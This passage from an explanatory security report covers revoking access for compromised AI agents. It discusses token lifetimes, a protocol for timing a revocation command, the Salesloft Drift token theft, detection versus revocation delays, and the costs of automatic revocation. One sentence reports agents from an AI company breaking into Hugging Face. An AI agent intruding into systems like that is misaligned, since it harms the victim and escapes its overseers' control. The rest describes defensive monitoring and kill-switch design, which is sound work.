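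Microsoft also lets event-responsive tokens last up to 28 hours because it relies on revocation events to stop them early. If nobody triggers an event, a thief working at 10 actions a second could take about a million actions with one token. Only 7 of the 33 services issued tokens with the longer lifetime. Insinuator recommends setting a required sign-in frequency, which brings the lifetime back to 60 to 90 minutes.

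These timings are for user accounts, so they are only a rough guide for agents, which usually have software accounts. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, revocation events for software accounts work only with Microsoft Graph. They don't work for managed identities, the accounts that Microsoft's cloud creates and maintains for programs. An operator who runs agents on Entra should time a revocation with one of those agents before relying on these figures.

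### Timing Pilot Protocol

None of these measurements covers Pilot Protocol, whose developers say that `untrust` locks an agent out within milliseconds. It isn't clear whether anyone outside the project has timed the command. The test would take little effort, because one person can run both agents.

The tester sets up A and B with manual approval and no shared network, and has A send B 1,000 numbered messages a second. B's application writes down each message's number and the time on B's clock. A script on the same machine notes the time, runs `untrust`, and notes the time again when the command returns. Then

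revocation window = time of the last message B's application accepted − time the command started

Both times come from B's clock, so the two machines' clocks don't have to agree. At 1,000 messages a second, the result is accurate to about a millisecond. Leon's rate of three to five requests a second was enough to measure delays of several minutes but would be far too slow here.

A should keep sending after the first failure and try new connections and single datagrams. A few runs should last more than an hour, because Pilot refreshes its list of automatically trusted agents hourly. The tester also needs runs without a revocation, to check whether the network loses messages on its own. Other runs should put B under heavy load, disconnect the registry, or have A ignore the revocation notice.

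The number of runs decides how strong a claim the results can support. If the lockout works in all of n runs, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at the usual 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 63% after three runs, 26% after ten and 0.3% after a thousand. A thousand short runs would take a few hours. The tester should publish the longest window as well as the median, since an attacker benefits from the worst case.

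### How long a compromise goes unnoticed

All these delays start when someone orders a revocation. The theft of Salesloft's tokens in August 2025 shows how much time can pass before that.

Drift is an AI chatbot from Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams. Companies put Drift on their websites and connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. OAuth tokens gave Drift access to those records. The thieves stole the tokens and used them directly, without needing to control the chatbot.

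In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report by Google's threat-intelligence group, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) date the misuse from 8 August to at least 18 August. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes a 20 August notice in which Salesloft said it had detected a problem that day. Field Effect, a security vendor, says Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August.

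| 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 August | First known misuse |
| 18 August | Latest misuse that Google reported |
| 19 or 20 August | Salesloft discovers the breach |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke the tokens |

The breach went unnoticed for 11 or 12 days, and revoking the tokens then took a day at most. Even if Salesloft had revoked every token within a second of discovering the breach, it might have stopped nothing, because the thieves may already have finished. They had searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other services, which revoking Drift's tokens did not disable.

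The intrusion began much earlier. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's note to clients, reports that intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June. If they took the tokens in that period, the tokens still worked at least five weeks later. A stolen five-minute token that the intruders couldn't renew would have expired by then, even if nobody had detected the theft.

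The revocation on 20 August also missed some tokens. On 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the thieves had used a separate set, for an email product, on 9 August, and Google then revoked those too. Learning about them had taken 19 days, and no revocation method could have acted on them sooner.

According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers.

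### Comparing detection with revocation

Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes a "kill switch" that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, can end an agent's process, stop it from restarting and cut off its network access. Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time", and then proving what that agent did.

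Whether he's right about time depends on how long it takes someone to notice the compromise. Suppose a compromised agent takes 10 harmful actions a second, its token lasts five minutes, and the issuer stops renewing the token as soon as anyone notices.

| Time to notice | Actions before anyone notices | Most actions afterwards | Share that comes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 | 3,000 | 99.7% |
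| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 3,000 | 33% |
| 12 days | 10,368,000 | 3,000 | 0.03% |

If detection takes ten minutes, the agent performs 6,000 actions before anyone responds and at most 3,000 more before the token expires. Halving the detection time would prevent as many actions as eliminating the token delay. When detection takes 12 days, as it did at Salesloft, the token's remaining lifetime hardly matters. But if a monitoring program detects the compromise within a second, nearly all the exposure comes from waiting for the token to expire, and deleting a key or pushing a revocation would remove most of that exposure.

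Parnes is therefore right about incidents like Salesloft's, but not about cases where detection is fast and revocation is slow, which do occur. By Leon's figures, a company that finds its Google API key on a public website one minute after posting it would typically wait another 16 minutes for the key's deletion to take full effect.

The table's percentages can also mislead on their own, because ending access immediately prevents up to 3,000 actions in every row. Those actions are just as harmful when detection is late, although the attacker may already have done the worst damage by then. An operator with a fixed budget should compare the cost of each improvement. Deleting a peer's key takes a single command, whereas cutting detection time from ten minutes to five may need better monitoring of every agent.

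The other half of Parnes's point, about knowing which agent to stop, is easier to defend. Suppose the manufacturer sees that its copper orders are too large. The cause could be supplier A's prices, purchasing agent B, or a third agent that prepared the budget. Cutting off A stops the bad orders only if A is the cause. The logs may not help much. Leon found that Google's usage graph groups rejected requests from all deleted keys under "UNKNOWN", so an investigator can't tell from the graph whether a thief is still trying the leaked key or a legitimate program is using an old one.

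A kill switch also works only for the agent's operator. The manufacturer would have to persuade the supplier's staff to use theirs, and the time that takes is part of the delay.

### Automatic revocation

A monitoring program can revoke an agent without waiting for a person to notice and decide. That wait took up 25 of the 26 minutes in the earlier exposure example. Microsoft supports automatic revocation for some software accounts by treating a high-risk rating from its risk-detection service as a revocation event.

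ERNW's testers found that revoking a user account's access was slowest after high-risk events, often taking two to five minutes, because Microsoft has to calculate the risk before it can notify anyone. An agent that performs 10 actions a second could perform 1,200 to 3,000 in that time.

The main objection is that the program will sometimes be wrong, and even a low error rate produces many false alarms if the program checks often. Suppose it checks 1,000 agents once a minute and wrongly flags an honest agent in one check out of 10,000. Then

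1,000 agents × 1,440 minutes × 0.0001 = 144 false alarms a day

If one agent is compromised every 30 days, the program raises 4,320 false alarms for each real one. Even if it caught every attack, more than 99.9% of its alarms would be false.

Whether it should act alone depends on how much each mistake costs. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm that immediate action prevents, and C the cost of interrupting an honest agent. Automatic action pays off when

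p × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose immediate action on the one real compromise would prevent $50,000 of harm, and each mistaken revocation costs $200 while staff place orders by telephone. The 4,320 mistakes would cost $864,000, far more than automatic revocation would save. Now suppose the program only holds orders above $500 until someone has reviewed the alarm. If a review takes five minutes and staff time costs $60 an hour, each false alarm costs $5 and all of them cost $21,600. The hold is worth having if it prevents most of the same harm. However, the reviews would take 12 hours every day, and tired reviewers may start approving everything, so the operator still has good reason to reduce the error rate.

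These figures are based on false alarms being independent, which they often aren't. If the price of copper really jumps, the program may flag every copper supplier in the same minute. Automatic revocation would then cut the manufacturer off from all of them when it most needs to buy. The operator could require a person to approve any revocation after the third in an hour. An attacker who controls ten agents would benefit from that limit, but the orders above $500 would still be on hold.

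An attacker might also trigger revocations deliberately, without stealing a key or forging a notice. If a rival can feed A strange market data, A may pass on prices that look like an attack, and B's monitoring program will cut off A, an honest supplier.

Restoring access can take much longer than removing it. ERNW's testers usually saw SharePoint and Teams refuse a user within 40 seconds. If an administrator disables a user and immediately re-enables them, Microsoft says the account typically takes about 15 minutes to work again in those services and 35 to 40 minutes in Exchange. The interruption can therefore last much longer than a minute even if someone overturns a false alarm within that time, so the operator should use the time to full recovery when estimating C.

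False alarms can also change how people build agents. Microsoft warns that if a company disables agent identities altogether, existing agents may fail and developers may run agents under ordinary application accounts, where administrators have less visibility. Frequent mistaken revocations could lead developers to do the same, and the monitoring program would then miss more real attacks.

A narrower response helps because it lowers C. At GitHub, for example, the response to a leaked access token can leave the user's SSH keys in place.

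Better evidence also helps, because it raises p. Larsen and colleagues published the names that the Salesloft thieves' software gave when it connected to Salesforce. One was "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", which a company could block with little risk if none of its own programs used it. Another was the standard name of a common Python library, so revoking every program that used it would cut off many legitimate ones.

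The Salesloft thieves searched customer records for AWS keys, so a company could also plant a fake AWS key in its records and watch for anyone trying to use it. No legitimate program needs that key, so an agent that tries it is very likely compromised or following an attacker's instructions. The company can then easily justify revoking that agent immediately, without waiting for a person.
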